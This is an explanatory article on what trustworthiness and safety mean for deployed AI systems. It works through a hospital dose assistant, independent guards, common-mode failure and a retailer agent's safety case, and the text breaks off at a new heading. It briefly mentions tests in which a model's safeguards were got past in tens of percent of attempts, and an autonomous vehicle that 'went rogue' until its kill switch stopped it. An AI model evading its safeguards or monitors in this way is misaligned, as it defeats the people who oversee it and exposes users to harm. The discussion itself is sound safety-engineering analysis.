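# Trustworthiness and safety in deployed AI systems, and why safety has to be kept up

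## What "trustworthy" and "safe" mean when said of an AI system

Engineers, buyers and regulators look for trustworthiness and safety in artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people use for real work. A system is trustworthy if people would be right to rely on it, and safe if its use does not expose anyone to an unacceptable risk of harm. Official documents often mention the two together, and some treat one as part of the other, but a system can deserve trust in several respects and still be unsafe where it runs.

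A hospital might use an AI assistant to propose drug doses. The doctor names a drug, the assistant proposes a dose based on the age, weight and kidney results in the patient's record, and a pharmacist checks the order before a nurse gives the drug. Whether the assistant is trustworthy depends on whether its doses are accurate, whether it shows how it arrived at them, whether it keeps the records private, and whether people outside the vendor can check any of this. Safety concerns how likely it is that using the assistant in this hospital will harm a patient, and whether that is unlikely enough. An assistant that is accurate, transparent and keeps records private may still be unsafe on a children's ward if its vendor built it for adults. A much cruder one may be safe if a pharmacist recalculates every dose, even though no doctor should rely on it alone.

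### Safety

Complex technologies are rarely free of all danger, so safety engineers usually call a system safe when its remaining risk is acceptable. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) applies this idea to AI, defining safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". To apply this definition, an operator has to know what could go wrong, how often, how badly, and how much of that risk the people affected will accept.

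Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use "hazard" to mean a circumstance that carries an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. One hazard of the drug-dose assistant is that it could misplace a decimal point and propose ten times the right dose. This may not lead to harm, since the pharmacist may catch the error or the patient may tolerate the drug. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, and engineers commonly multiply the two.

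Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant proposes 2,000 doses a day and one in 50,000 is ten times too high. That is about 14.6 errors a year. If the pharmacist catches nineteen out of twenty, about 0.73 a year reach a patient. If one in ten of those causes a serious injury, the hospital should expect one such injury in about fourteen years. Now suppose the ward is short of staff, and the pharmacist, who has got used to the assistant being right, catches only four out of five. The expected interval drops to about three and a half years. The model hasn't changed, so a test of its accuracy would give the same result.

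The multiplication gives a rate of one serious injury in fourteen years, but it can't determine whether that rate is acceptable. Habli calls acceptability a social notion that depends on who is accepting the risk and on the other circumstances. Patients may accept the rate if doctors working alone make the same mistake more often, but they may reject it if the benefit is mostly a smaller wage bill. Past clinical performance may also be the wrong benchmark for situations that the clinicians never faced. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, add that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk and that the criteria vary by industry and application.

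Fearnley and Habli also trace a change in which harms count. Safety engineers have mostly counted harm to human health (meaning injury, death and severe psychological damage), property and the environment. People discussing AI now also count systemic injustice, human extinction and milder effects on mood and mental wellbeing. This change hardly matters when judging whether a drug-dose assistant is safe, since everyone counts an overdose as harm, but it may decide the answer for a companion chatbot. People who disagree about whether the chatbot is safe should first find out whether they are counting the same harms.

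Habli's second definition is *protection* from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. This protection often comes "through constant technological and social adjustments to changing and uncertain contexts", and its purpose is to bring about the freedom in the first definition. The two are interwoven, as Habli says, but freedom from unacceptable risk is a condition that a ward may or may not be in on a given day, while protection is an activity that people have to keep doing. The pharmacist recalculates, a technician updates the drug list, and a manager notices that the night shift is one person short. In the invented example, the ward stopped being free from unacceptable risk because this work weakened.

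### Trustworthiness

*Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022), a vocabulary for information technology from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verifiable means that people can measure this ability or demonstrate it with objective evidence. A note to the definition lists fifteen characteristics that may matter, depending on the sector and product, including safety, accuracy, privacy, reliability and transparency. The joint committee behind the vocabulary, ISO/IEC JTC 1, gathered contributions and distilled what they had in common, which may be why the definition is so general.

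Because the definition requires verifiability, an assistant is not trustworthy if its vendor lets nobody check its accuracy, even if the vendor is certain of it. "Expectations" is the weaker part of the definition, because people can expect the wrong things. If the hospital's doctors think only about adults, an assistant that performs very badly with children still meets all their expectations. A better definition is that a system is trustworthy if it meets the justified expectations of those who rely on it, in a way they can check.

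*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: safety, validity and reliability, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness with harmful bias controlled. Validity and reliability are the base for the others. NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict, as when a more accurate model is harder to interpret, and that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". On that view, excellent privacy protection does not make up for poor safety.

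NIST borrows the ISO/IEC definition of a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Because this definition ties safety to stated conditions, an operator can't assume that a system found safe on adult wards is also safe for children. The definition also sets no acceptable level of danger. Read strictly, it would make any drug-dose assistant unsafe, since every one of them will eventually endanger somebody, so in practice the people who apply it have to decide how much danger to tolerate. Habli's definition has the advantage of making that decision explicit.

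The list and its terms are not fixed. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is under revision, and in July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The characteristics remain in use. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) builds NIST's planned guidance for operators of critical infrastructure on them. Governments also differ. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared American guidance with that of Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in late 2023. It found six terms common to all five, and safety was not among them. The shared terms also had different definitions, for example on what makes a system fair and who is accountable for an accident.

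### Which term contains which

ISO/IEC and NIST both treat safety as part of trustworthiness. So does the European Union, whose expert group in 2019 made "technical robustness and safety" one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act turned those requirements into legal duties for high-risk systems. Ferrario and Hatherley interpret the Act to mean that a system is trustworthy in a context of use to the extent that it functions correctly there, which means meeting a set of explicit requirements.

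Engineers in dependable computing had their own vocabulary well before this. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined dependability as the ability to deliver service that can "justifiably be trusted". By their test, a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They defined safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and listed it as one attribute of dependability alongside availability, reliability, integrity and maintainability. They concluded that dependability and trustworthiness have essentially the same goals.

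AI developers often use these terms differently. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that people in AI tend to use "safety" for the property they want and "trustworthiness" for the means of getting it, such as careful training and testing of the model. This is a fair generalisation, but usage varies among developers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), written for NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, describes trustworthiness as a combination of safety, security and assurance practices such as testing and auditing. A page later, it uses "safety" as the overall term for the whole system and includes security issues under it.

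| Usage | How the terms relate |
|---|---|
| Standards bodies (ISO/IEC, NIST) | Trustworthiness contains safety, next to privacy, security, reliability and others |
| EU policy, as Ferrario and Hatherley describe it | Trustworthiness contains safety, within one of seven requirements |
| Dependability engineering (Avižienis and colleagues) | Trustworthiness is roughly the same as dependability, which contains safety |
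| AI development, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it | Safety is the goal and trustworthiness the means |
| NVIDIA and Lakera (Ghosh and colleagues) | Trustworthiness contains safety, and safety also covers security issues |

The disagreement can cause misunderstandings in practice. When a vendor calls the drug-dose assistant trustworthy, a hospital engineer with a background in dependability may take this as a promise about the rate of dangerous failures. The vendor may have meant only that it trained and tested the model with care. The hospital can clarify the claim by asking which harm the vendor has in mind, in what setting, and how often it expects that harm to happen.

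### Neighbouring distinctions

A trusted system is one that people rely on. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", which doesn't require the dependence to be justified. Hospital staff who sign an assistant's proposals without reading them trust it a great deal. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that users learn over time when to believe a system, and that after an update their expectations may still fit the old version. Doctors may then keep believing an assistant that has got worse with kidney patients, or keep overruling one that has improved.

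ISO/IEC define reliability, roughly, as performing as required without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, so a reliable system can still be unsafe if its requirements don't ensure safety. An assistant that applies the adult formula to every patient without error for a year is reliable if its specification called for that formula, but it is dangerous to a two-year-old. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about whole systems. They say that many accidents come from unforeseen interactions among components that each met their requirements. Their examples include Three Mile Island and the crashes involving MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX.

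An unreliable system can still be safe if it fails in a harmless way. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train that comes to a halt when it fails. In a hospital, stopping is not always safe. If the assistant refuses to propose a dose whenever its data look odd, the refusal is harmless when the drug is a vitamin, but it could kill a patient with sepsis who needs an antibiotic within the hour. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict, and in many medical cases withholding the service is itself a hazard.

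It also matters whether "trustworthy" or "safe" describes the model, the system or the organisation that runs it. The model is the trained component that turns inputs into a proposed dose. The system includes the model and everything around it, including the patient record it reads, the screen, the dose limits and the pharmacist. Habli calls safety a property of the whole system, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that in AI agents (systems that plan and use software tools by themselves) it emerges from the interactions of models, tools and data. The same model can therefore be part of a safe system in one hospital and an unsafe one in another. ISO/IEC apply "trustworthy" to organisations as well as products, and a hospital may deserve more or less trust than its software. People disagree about whether the word fits an AI model at all, and Bloomfield and Rushby find it somewhat anthropomorphic.

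### What practitioners mean by "trustworthy"

The people who build and run such systems seem to have a simpler idea of trustworthiness than the standards bodies. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eighteen senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, in fields that included telecoms, defence, banking, carmaking and government. The interviewees largely agreed that a system is trustworthy if it does what it is supposed to do, every time, and nothing else. One of them, from defence surveillance, gave "talking to some secret server somewhere" as an example of what a system should not do. A banker wanted a process that performs as planned and that auditors can trace. Another interviewee said "I don't trust AI at all" and trusted only the human checks around the model.

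Generative AI fits this idea badly because its outputs vary. An interviewee in aviation planning called this the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, because most outputs are right but nobody can tell which ones are wrong. The interviewees disagreed about how to handle this. Some measure outcomes in use, some rely on staged engineering checks, some set statistical limits on error, and some restrict the AI to limit how far its mistakes can spread.

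The researchers found their interviewees partly through their own professional networks and did not aim for a representative sample. The interviewees' agreement is therefore evidence of how experienced engineers in rather different industries talk, and much weaker evidence of what patients or airline passengers expect. The shared definition also doesn't mention harm. "Does what it is supposed to do" is close to reliability, and the assistant with the adult formula would meet that standard.

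### Terms for the work of keeping a system safe

Assurance means justifying confidence that a system will not cause certain harms more often than a stated rate. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of once in a million demands, which would allow the hospital one harmful failure in 500 days at 2,000 proposals a day. They welcome efforts to make AI more reliable and distinguish them from assurance. A better model may fail less often, but it is not assured until someone can justify an upper limit on its rate of failure.

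People usually set out that justification in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Fearnley and Habli trace the practice to the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. In a safety case for the drug-dose assistant, the pharmacist's catch rate of nineteen in twenty would be a separate claim with its own evidence, and a sceptical reader could ask whether it holds at four in the morning.

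A guard is a separate mechanism that checks or limits what an AI component can cause. For the assistant, it could be a plain table of maximum doses that blocks any order above the ceiling. The table contains no AI and an engineer can check all of it, but if the ceiling depends on body weight, the recorded weight must be right. The operator chooses how much to rely on the guard and how much on the model, but keeping the two separate matters either way. A telecoms architect in the study by Bosch and colleagues wanted code and its guardrails to come from independent AI systems, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only testers of their own work.

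Every safety finding is made for a particular version, set of users, tools, setting and safeguards. Another interviewee described engineers who extended the autonomy of a five-million-dollar underwater vehicle without first repeating the controlled test cycle. In a controlled environment, the vehicle got past its third obstacle, "went rogue" and triggered its kill switch. The kill switch worked, but the earlier test results had stopped applying when the engineers changed what the vehicle could do. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, the EU's AI Act similarly requires the provider of a high-risk system to have it assessed again if a change that the original assessment did not foresee affects its compliance or alters its purpose.

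Governance design means the roles, rules, thresholds, reviews and powers an organisation intends to use to keep risk acceptable. In the hospital, it would specify who may raise a dose ceiling, how many overridden warnings in a week prompt a review, and whether the night pharmacist can switch the assistant off without contacting a manager first.

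## Telling the two apart in a deployment and deciding what to rely on

Some deployed systems are trustworthy but not safe, some are safe but not trustworthy, and others are both or neither. An operator therefore cannot judge a system's safety only from evidence about the system itself, such as its error rate. The operator also has to trace how an error could reach and hurt someone, and check what would stop it.

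### The four combinations

A system can be trustworthy and safe without being very accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a procedure in which a large language model (an AI that generates text) extracts the properties of materials from scientific papers, then criticises and corrects its own output. About 90% of the entries are right. Suppose a laboratory uses the procedure to decide which papers to read. The researchers know that about one entry in ten is wrong and can check any entry against its source, so the procedure does what they are justified in expecting. This use is also safe, because a wrong entry wastes only an afternoon of someone's time.

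OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text, comes close to being trustworthy but unsafe. OpenAI published the model, so anyone can measure how well it transcribes, and it is good enough for the minutes of most meetings. But Bloomfield and Rushby note that it sometimes adds phrases nobody spoke, which in medical records can produce incorrect lists of prescribed drugs. An error like this once in a thousand recordings would be a nuisance in meeting minutes, but a hospital that transcribed a thousand consultations a day and filed them unread could record the wrong drugs for one patient a day.

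The opposite case is an unreliable model inside a system that limits what it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft, flown by AI, that counts as safe as long as it stays within a "geofence", a defined block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft crosses the boundary. This guard works without anyone having to understand the AI's decisions, because the hazard is easy to describe and position can be measured without AI. However, it only deals with the hazard of leaving the geofence. The aircraft could still fall on someone inside, so the operator has to keep people out. Operators can sometimes redesign a task to make such a guard possible, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track.

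Uber's self-driving test car was neither trustworthy nor safe when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Its software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) using a crude system of priorities. Radar detected the victim, who was walking a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, it used lidar data to reclassify her repeatedly, switching among "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". The software therefore never correctly predicted her path, and nothing else stopped the car in time.

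| Deployment | Trustworthy? | Safe? | What could change whether it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model listing material properties to guide reading | Yes | Yes | An engineer puts the values into a design without checking them |
| Whisper writing drug lists that nobody reviews | Largely | No | A clinician compares each list with the prescriptions |
| AI-flown aircraft inside a geofence | No | Yes, over empty land | People move into the area below |
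| Uber's test car in 2018 | No | No | A separate system brakes for any obstacle, whatever its type |

Each of these changes happens outside the AI model.

### Whether an AI can be trustworthy at all

Some philosophers don't think the word "trustworthy" can apply to a machine. Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts behind the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, criticized them on these grounds in a 2019 article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject but dismissed their guiding idea as "conceptual nonsense". In Metzinger's view, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

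The fuller argument is that someone who trusts a friend assumes the friend wishes them well or has accepted an obligation to them. They feel betrayed if the friend lets them down, but only disappointed if their car won't start. Present AI systems have no goodwill or obligations, and they can't take responsibility for what they do. AI can still qualify for trust if trust is defined as a rational bet on performance, but critics say this is only reliance under another name. They also fear that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it. A hospital that accepted this argument would write error rates into its contract, avoid the word "trustworthy", and name the people responsible for a wrong dose, all of which are good habits even if the argument fails.

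The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to stop questioning it, an account that does apply to objects. A climber who trusts a rope ignores it and concentrates on the next move, and this kind of trust doesn't require goodwill from the rope. Critics of trustworthy AI have used this account to argue that if trust is an unquestioning attitude, encouraging people to trust AI encourages negligence, and if trust instead requires goodwill or a two-way relationship, it makes no sense to speak of trusting AI.

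Whether it is negligent to trust an AI assistant without questioning it depends on who is trusting it. A patient can reasonably take a dose without investigating it, because hospital staff are paid to do that. The patient is relying on the hospital's arrangements more than on the software. But a pharmacist who stopped questioning the assistant would be negligent. The hospital should decide which staff must keep questioning it and give them enough time to do so.

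A natural reply to the dilemma is that "trustworthy" only means that people have good grounds for believing the output, and that a track record provides those grounds. Suppose an oncologist is right about 950 out of 1,000 patients and an AI is right about 990. If they disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy, the AI's answer seems better supported.

The critics answer that errors differ in kind as well as in number. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger labels photographs of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Anyone who saw this would doubt what Roger knew about cubes. Image classifiers make such mistakes. In one case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. The critics call an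 error "strange" if it results from a feature of the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and the answer looks wildly wrong to anyone who knows the right one. Some unaltered photographs cause strange errors too.

Suppose that, per 1,000 patients, the oncologist makes 50 errors and the AI makes ten, and that one in 100 of the oncologist's errors is grave, against one in ten of the AI's. The AI then makes a fifth as many errors but twice as many grave ones, an average of one per 1,000 patients against the oncologist's 0.5. A hospital comparing the two therefore has to record how serious each error was as well as how many there were.

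The critics also argue that nobody can foresee what strange errors will look like, and they favour compensating injured patients without first finding someone to blame. They consider banning models whose answers can be too strange, but no amount of testing can show that a model will never exceed the limit, and the ban might exclude accurate models in favour of worse ones. However, an operator can contain an error without foreseeing it. A table of maximum doses will block a hundredfold overdose whatever caused it. Strange errors are more worrying when they look normal, as an ordinary dose of the wrong drug does.

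Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. Pritchard uses "safe" in a special sense, for an outcome that could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute that opened 99 times in 100 but came close to failing on every jump would be reliable but unsafe, and so untrustworthy. Pritchard thinks generative AI is like this as a source of information. It is usually right, but it could easily have been wrong, because it produces false statements and non-existent references in the same way as true ones.

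The parachute is not an ideal example, since a 1% chance of death is unacceptable whether or not the other 99 jumps were close calls. Pritchard's practical advice doesn't depend on that example. People can gain knowledge using generative AI if they check its output against something independent, but not by relying on the output alone. In the hospital, that would rule out giving a dose only because the assistant proposed it.

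Defenders of "trustworthy AI" accept that machines lack goodwill and propose a separate notion of trust for them. They hold that trust in AI, like trust in people, begins with reliability but requires more. For AI, this includes fairness, openness to inspection and respect for human decisions. They point to software that detects skin cancer, which has matched or beaten doctors in tests. Some versions do significantly worse on dark skin, and an overall accuracy figure hides this. The example does not settle the question, because a hospital could describe the same fault as unreliability for some patients. Their argument about responsibility is stronger, because no error rate determines who should answer for a diagnosis that nobody can explain. A hospital that agreed with them would test the software separately on each group of patients and decide who oversees it before using it.

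### How much credit to give the AI

Whichever of these positions it takes, the hospital has to decide how far its safety should depend on the model being right. Bloomfield and Rushby place the options on a spectrum by how much "credit" the safety argument gives the AI component. At one end is what they call the dependability perspective, which in its pure form gives the AI no credit and relies entirely on the guards and backups around it. At the other end is the trustworthiness perspective, which claims full assurance for the AI itself based on careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Most real systems are somewhere in between.

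Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end because nobody understands a large neural network well enough to justify a claim that it will very rarely fail. Engineers justify such claims by understanding how a component works, with testing in support. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this some way from the understanding that assurance requires. They compare the AI to bought-in software of uncertain origin, which builders of critical systems have had to handle for years.

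Guarding a component is hard, as their analysis of self-driving cars shows. The car has to perceive its surroundings and then choose an action. A guard can check the action with ordinary physics, for example by calculating whether the car can stop in the distance available. But if the guard relies on the same AI to perceive the road, it will also miss any pedestrian the AI has overlooked. Even if engineers verified every line of such a guard's code, they could not give assurance that it would prevent a collision.

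A guard with its own radar and simple emergency brakes avoids this problem, but it reacts crudely. Suppose the main system correctly recognises an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The guard detects only an obstruction and slams on the brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a layer between the main system and the guard, a second AI focused on safety, which might change lanes early as a precaution. They take the idea from nuclear power stations, which usually have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within bounds, and a shutdown system. The strong safety claim depends on the shutdown system alone. Shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes them rarer.

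By the same reasoning, restrictions that developers build into a language model should count for little as guards. They depend on the model's interpretation of the request, so if the model misunderstands it, both the answer and the restriction can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that built-in restrictions can help but don't think anyone can provide assurance that they do. They also worry that as models improve, the people who build on them will remove external checks.

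*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws a related contrast between "upstream" work, which examines a general model and its capabilities, and "downstream" work, which examines a product where people use it. The same humanoid robot needs different protections in a care home, where it touches frail people, and in a factory, where maintenance staff must be able to disable it before they approach. McDermid and colleagues observe that attempts to get round a model's safeguards have succeeded in tens of percent of tests, while safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million operations. They add that nobody can tell how much this gap matters without knowing where the model will be used.

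### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, give another reason not to require the AI itself to be safe: the requirement makes it less useful. Developers may have to choose a simpler type of AI that they can analyse, restrict what it learns, or add a monitor that rejects any output that breaks its rules, even when that output is better than anything the rules allow. In each case, the operator loses some of the performance they bought the AI for.

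The main example is an industrial control system, such as one that runs a chemical plant. The plant already has conventional control logic that works fairly well and a separate safety function that engineers have verified. The operator adds an AI that might run the plant more efficiently and a monitor that tracks the plant's state. In each cycle of reading sensors and adjusting equipment, the monitor decides whether the AI or the conventional logic will control the next one. If the AI starts to push the plant out of its normal range, the monitor gives control back to the conventional logic. If that doesn't work, the safety function intervenes, as it would have before the AI was added.

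In this design, a bad decision by the AI may interrupt production, but it shouldn't hurt anyone. Winther and Fredriksen therefore call the AI's faults a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous assurance than a safety problem. The operator has to show that the AI and the monitor can't interfere with the safety function, but not that the AI makes good decisions. The AI can even keep learning while it runs the plant.

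The other scenario has no separate safety function, because the old control logic used to keep the plant safe by itself. The operator now has to prove more: that the monitor will detect trouble and hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old logic can recover from there, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail. Whether the old logic can recover in time depends on how quickly conditions in the plant can change. Suppose a reactor becomes dangerous at 200°C, the monitor hands over at 180°C, and the old logic needs four minutes to stop a rise in temperature. If the temperature can rise by at most two degrees a minute, it will peak at no more than 188°C. If it can rise by ten degrees a minute, it could reach 200°C after two minutes, so the design is unsafe.

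Winther and Fredriksen apply the same idea to cars. They see no safety problem in using AI for adaptive cruise control or blind-spot warnings, because a separate function, which can use radar or lidar with simple rules, prevents collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby are less confident in such a function. They cite American data on 5.9 million crashes in 37 categories, of which forward collisions are only a part. Tests by the American Automobile Association found existing emergency braking somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. Winther and Fredriksen also say that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, for example in autonomous driving.

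The disagreement is mostly about how many hazards a conventional guard can cover, which varies by industry. A chemical plant can often shut down safely, but in a hospital, withholding a drug can itself be a hazard. Even the assistant's "reliability problems" can hurt a patient there, so somebody must be ready to supply the right dose when the table blocks an order.

### When the model and the guard share a blind spot

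Multiplying the failure rates of a system and its guard gives the rate at which errors get past both only if the two fail independently. Suppose, with new figures, that the drug-dose assistant makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 proposals, and that the table of maximum doses misses one in 1,000 dangerous errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous dose gets past both once in a million proposals, or about 0.73 times a year at 2,000 proposals a day.

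Now suppose that 5% of the dangerous errors come from a wrong weight in the patient's record. A nurse weighs a child at 44 pounds, which is 20 kilograms, but the record says 44 kilograms. The assistant proposes more than twice the right dose. The table reads the same record and allows more than twice the right maximum, so it misses every error of this type. It still misses only one in 1,000 of the rest. The overall rate is then:

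1/1,000 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1/1,000) = 0.00005095, or about 51 in a million.

That is about 37 dangerous doses a year, or one every ten days. The table fails because it depends on the same information as the assistant, even though it contains no AI and may have no faults of its own.

| Change to the system | Dangerous doses that get past the guard, per million proposals |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
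| The guard becomes ten times better at catching the other errors | 50 |
| The assistant makes half as many dangerous errors | 25 |
| The shared blind spot shrinks from 5% of errors to 1% | 11 |

The hospital would gain a great deal from a scale that sends the child's weight directly to the table, or from a rule that flags any weight unlikely for the child's age. A more carefully prepared table would add almost nothing.

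When several components fail in the same way at the same time, safety engineers call it a common-mode failure. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the components' failure rates "simplistic" for this reason. They see no feasible way to prove that two components fail independently, and no strong reason to believe it, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret. In their example, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a self-driving Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Two perception systems from different teams might both have failed there, because neither team is likely to have tested for such a situation.

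Bloomfield and Rushby do think it is feasible to establish modest confidence in independence, and to find signs that it is missing. The hospital could review every dangerous proposal, including those that the table let through. The assistant makes about two dangerous proposals a day. If the table catches 59 in a row, which takes about a month, the hospital can be 95% confident that the table misses fewer than one in 20. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than two in 1,000, the hospital would need it to catch about 1,500 in a row, which would take about two years. The reviewers would also need to identify dangerous doses without relying on the recorded weight, or they would miss the same ones as the table.

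### Tasks that have no simple guard

People who work on the model itself can reply that many tasks have nothing like a maximum dose. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, concede much of this, even though they want engineers to "stop trying to align AI models". They arrange systems by how much of the work the AI does, from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". The systems at the far end are general language models that write software, conduct research or deal with customers. Correct results in these tasks are hard to specify or check for, and failures can still have serious consequences. Bloomfield and Rushby also think that when AI does most of the work, checking it will probably take more AI.

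Suppose the hospital asks its assistant to write the summary that patients take home. Ordinary software can compare the drugs in the summary with the prescriptions. No simple rule can detect that the summary omits the one symptom that should bring the patient back to hospital. A doctor might notice the omission, but people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, and a doctor who has read 200 good summaries may skim the next one.

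Improving the model may be the most effective measure available against errors like this omission. It also helps where guards exist. In the dose example, halving the assistant's dangerous errors halved the harm without any change to the table. Advocates of guards are therefore wrong if they treat work on the model as secondary in every deployment. They can still ask for evidence of how rarely the improved model fails, but that evidence is hard to produce for open-ended tasks, because people must first agree on what counts as a failure.

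Using one AI to check another is a partial answer. Some developers' safety arguments for advanced models would even rely on an AI adviser's judgement that a model is safe. McDermid and colleagues consider this especially prone to common-mode failure, unless the adviser is a different model with different training data. They warn that models that seem different are likely to have similar limitations if they learned from the same data. The same may be true if developers adapted both from one general model.

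An AI checker can be useful without being independent, as long as the operator doesn't overstate how well it works. If a second model misses one in five of the first model's dangerous errors, it removes four-fifths of the harm. If the first model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 times, the pair lets through 200 dangerous errors per million. That may be worthwhile for a draft that a doctor will read carefully, but it is 200 times the rate that seemed achievable with the independent dose table.

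Some open-ended work is easier to check than to do. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method in which a language model translates a written requirement into a formal, mathematical one. A conventional verification tool returns any faults it finds, and the model tries again until the result passes. If a sound tool can verify an answer, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at it, although the tool can only check the properties somebody has given it. Operators can also run the same case several times with only the person's race or sex changed, and investigate if the decisions differ.

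The hospital can use these methods to divide the task. The assistant could fill in the drugs, test results and appointments, which ordinary software can compare with the hospital's records, and the doctor could write the warning signs. This saves less time than having the assistant write the whole summary, but it leaves fewer errors that only an attentive reader could catch. If those errors are still too frequent or too serious, the hospital should not use the assistant for discharge summaries.

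## Working out how far a pre-release safety finding reaches

The examples so far assumed that the hospital knew how often its assistant made mistakes. In practice, someone has to estimate the error rate before release, mostly from tests, and the estimate often supports a much weaker claim than people expect.

### Stating a claim that evidence could refute

Suppose a large online retailer wants an AI agent to handle a million customer conversations a day. One hazard is that the agent will tell a customer that a recalled product, such as a charger that can catch fire, is safe to use. Nobody can test the bare statement that the agent is safe, but the retailer could test this one:

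> In the six months after release, version 4 of the agent, with its current tools and recall filter, will call a recalled product safe in at most one in a million typed conversations with British customers.

This claim specifies a harmful event, a tolerable rate, the assessed conditions and a period. If the retailer adds voice calls, opens in Ireland or installs version 5, the claim no longer covers what the agent is doing. It also covers only one hazard. The retailer would need a separate claim about, for example, the risk that the agent gives a customer's address to the customer's violent former partner.

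An error rate of one in a million means about one wrong answer a day. If one in 1,000 of those wrong answers leads to a fire or an injury, the retailer should expect one such incident about every three years. The public may not accept that rate even if human staff would do worse. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, on self-driving cars: "A ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough." Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and Diess thought even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that such cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

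A precise safety claim is of little use if it omits the hazard that matters. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) list eight steps in building a critical system, from describing its environment and analysing its hazards to verifying the software and writing the safety case. They know of no accident in a modern aircraft that happened because engineers failed to verify the software against its requirements. The failures came from requirements that did not cover every hazard, such as the failure of a single sensor on the 737 MAX.

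### A short safety case

The argument in a safety case breaks the top claim into smaller claims until evidence can directly support each one. The retailer's agent can mislead a customer only if it calls a recalled product safe and the filter then fails to stop the message. The filter is ordinary software that looks up each product in the recall list and replaces any reassurance about a recalled one with the official warning.

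| Claim | Support | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A customer receives false reassurance in at most one conversation in a million | The two claims below, multiplied together | Every message passes through the filter |
| The agent calls a recalled product safe in at most 3 conversations in 10,000 | It made no such mistake in 10,000 randomly chosen tests | Customers ask what they asked last month; reviewers recognise every mistake; the vendor leaves the model alone |
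| The filter misses at most 1 in 300 of these mistakes | It caught all 900 false reassurances in a separate test | The 900 resemble the agent's real mistakes; the recall list is up to date |

Multiplying 3 in 10,000 by 1 in 300 gives one in a million. This doesn't require the agent and the filter to fail independently, because the 1 in 300 is supposed to be the share of the agent's own mistakes that the filter misses. However, the retailer had to write the 900 false reassurances itself, and they may be easier to catch than real ones. A customer who bought a charger second-hand may describe it without naming it, and the filter can't look up a product that nobody has named. The retailer also has 95% confidence in each of the two lower figures, so its confidence that both are right may be as low as 90%.

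The retailer can use the list of assumptions to decide what to monitor after release. If the staff who maintain the recall list fall a week behind, the safety case no longer holds, even though the agent and the filter have not changed.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

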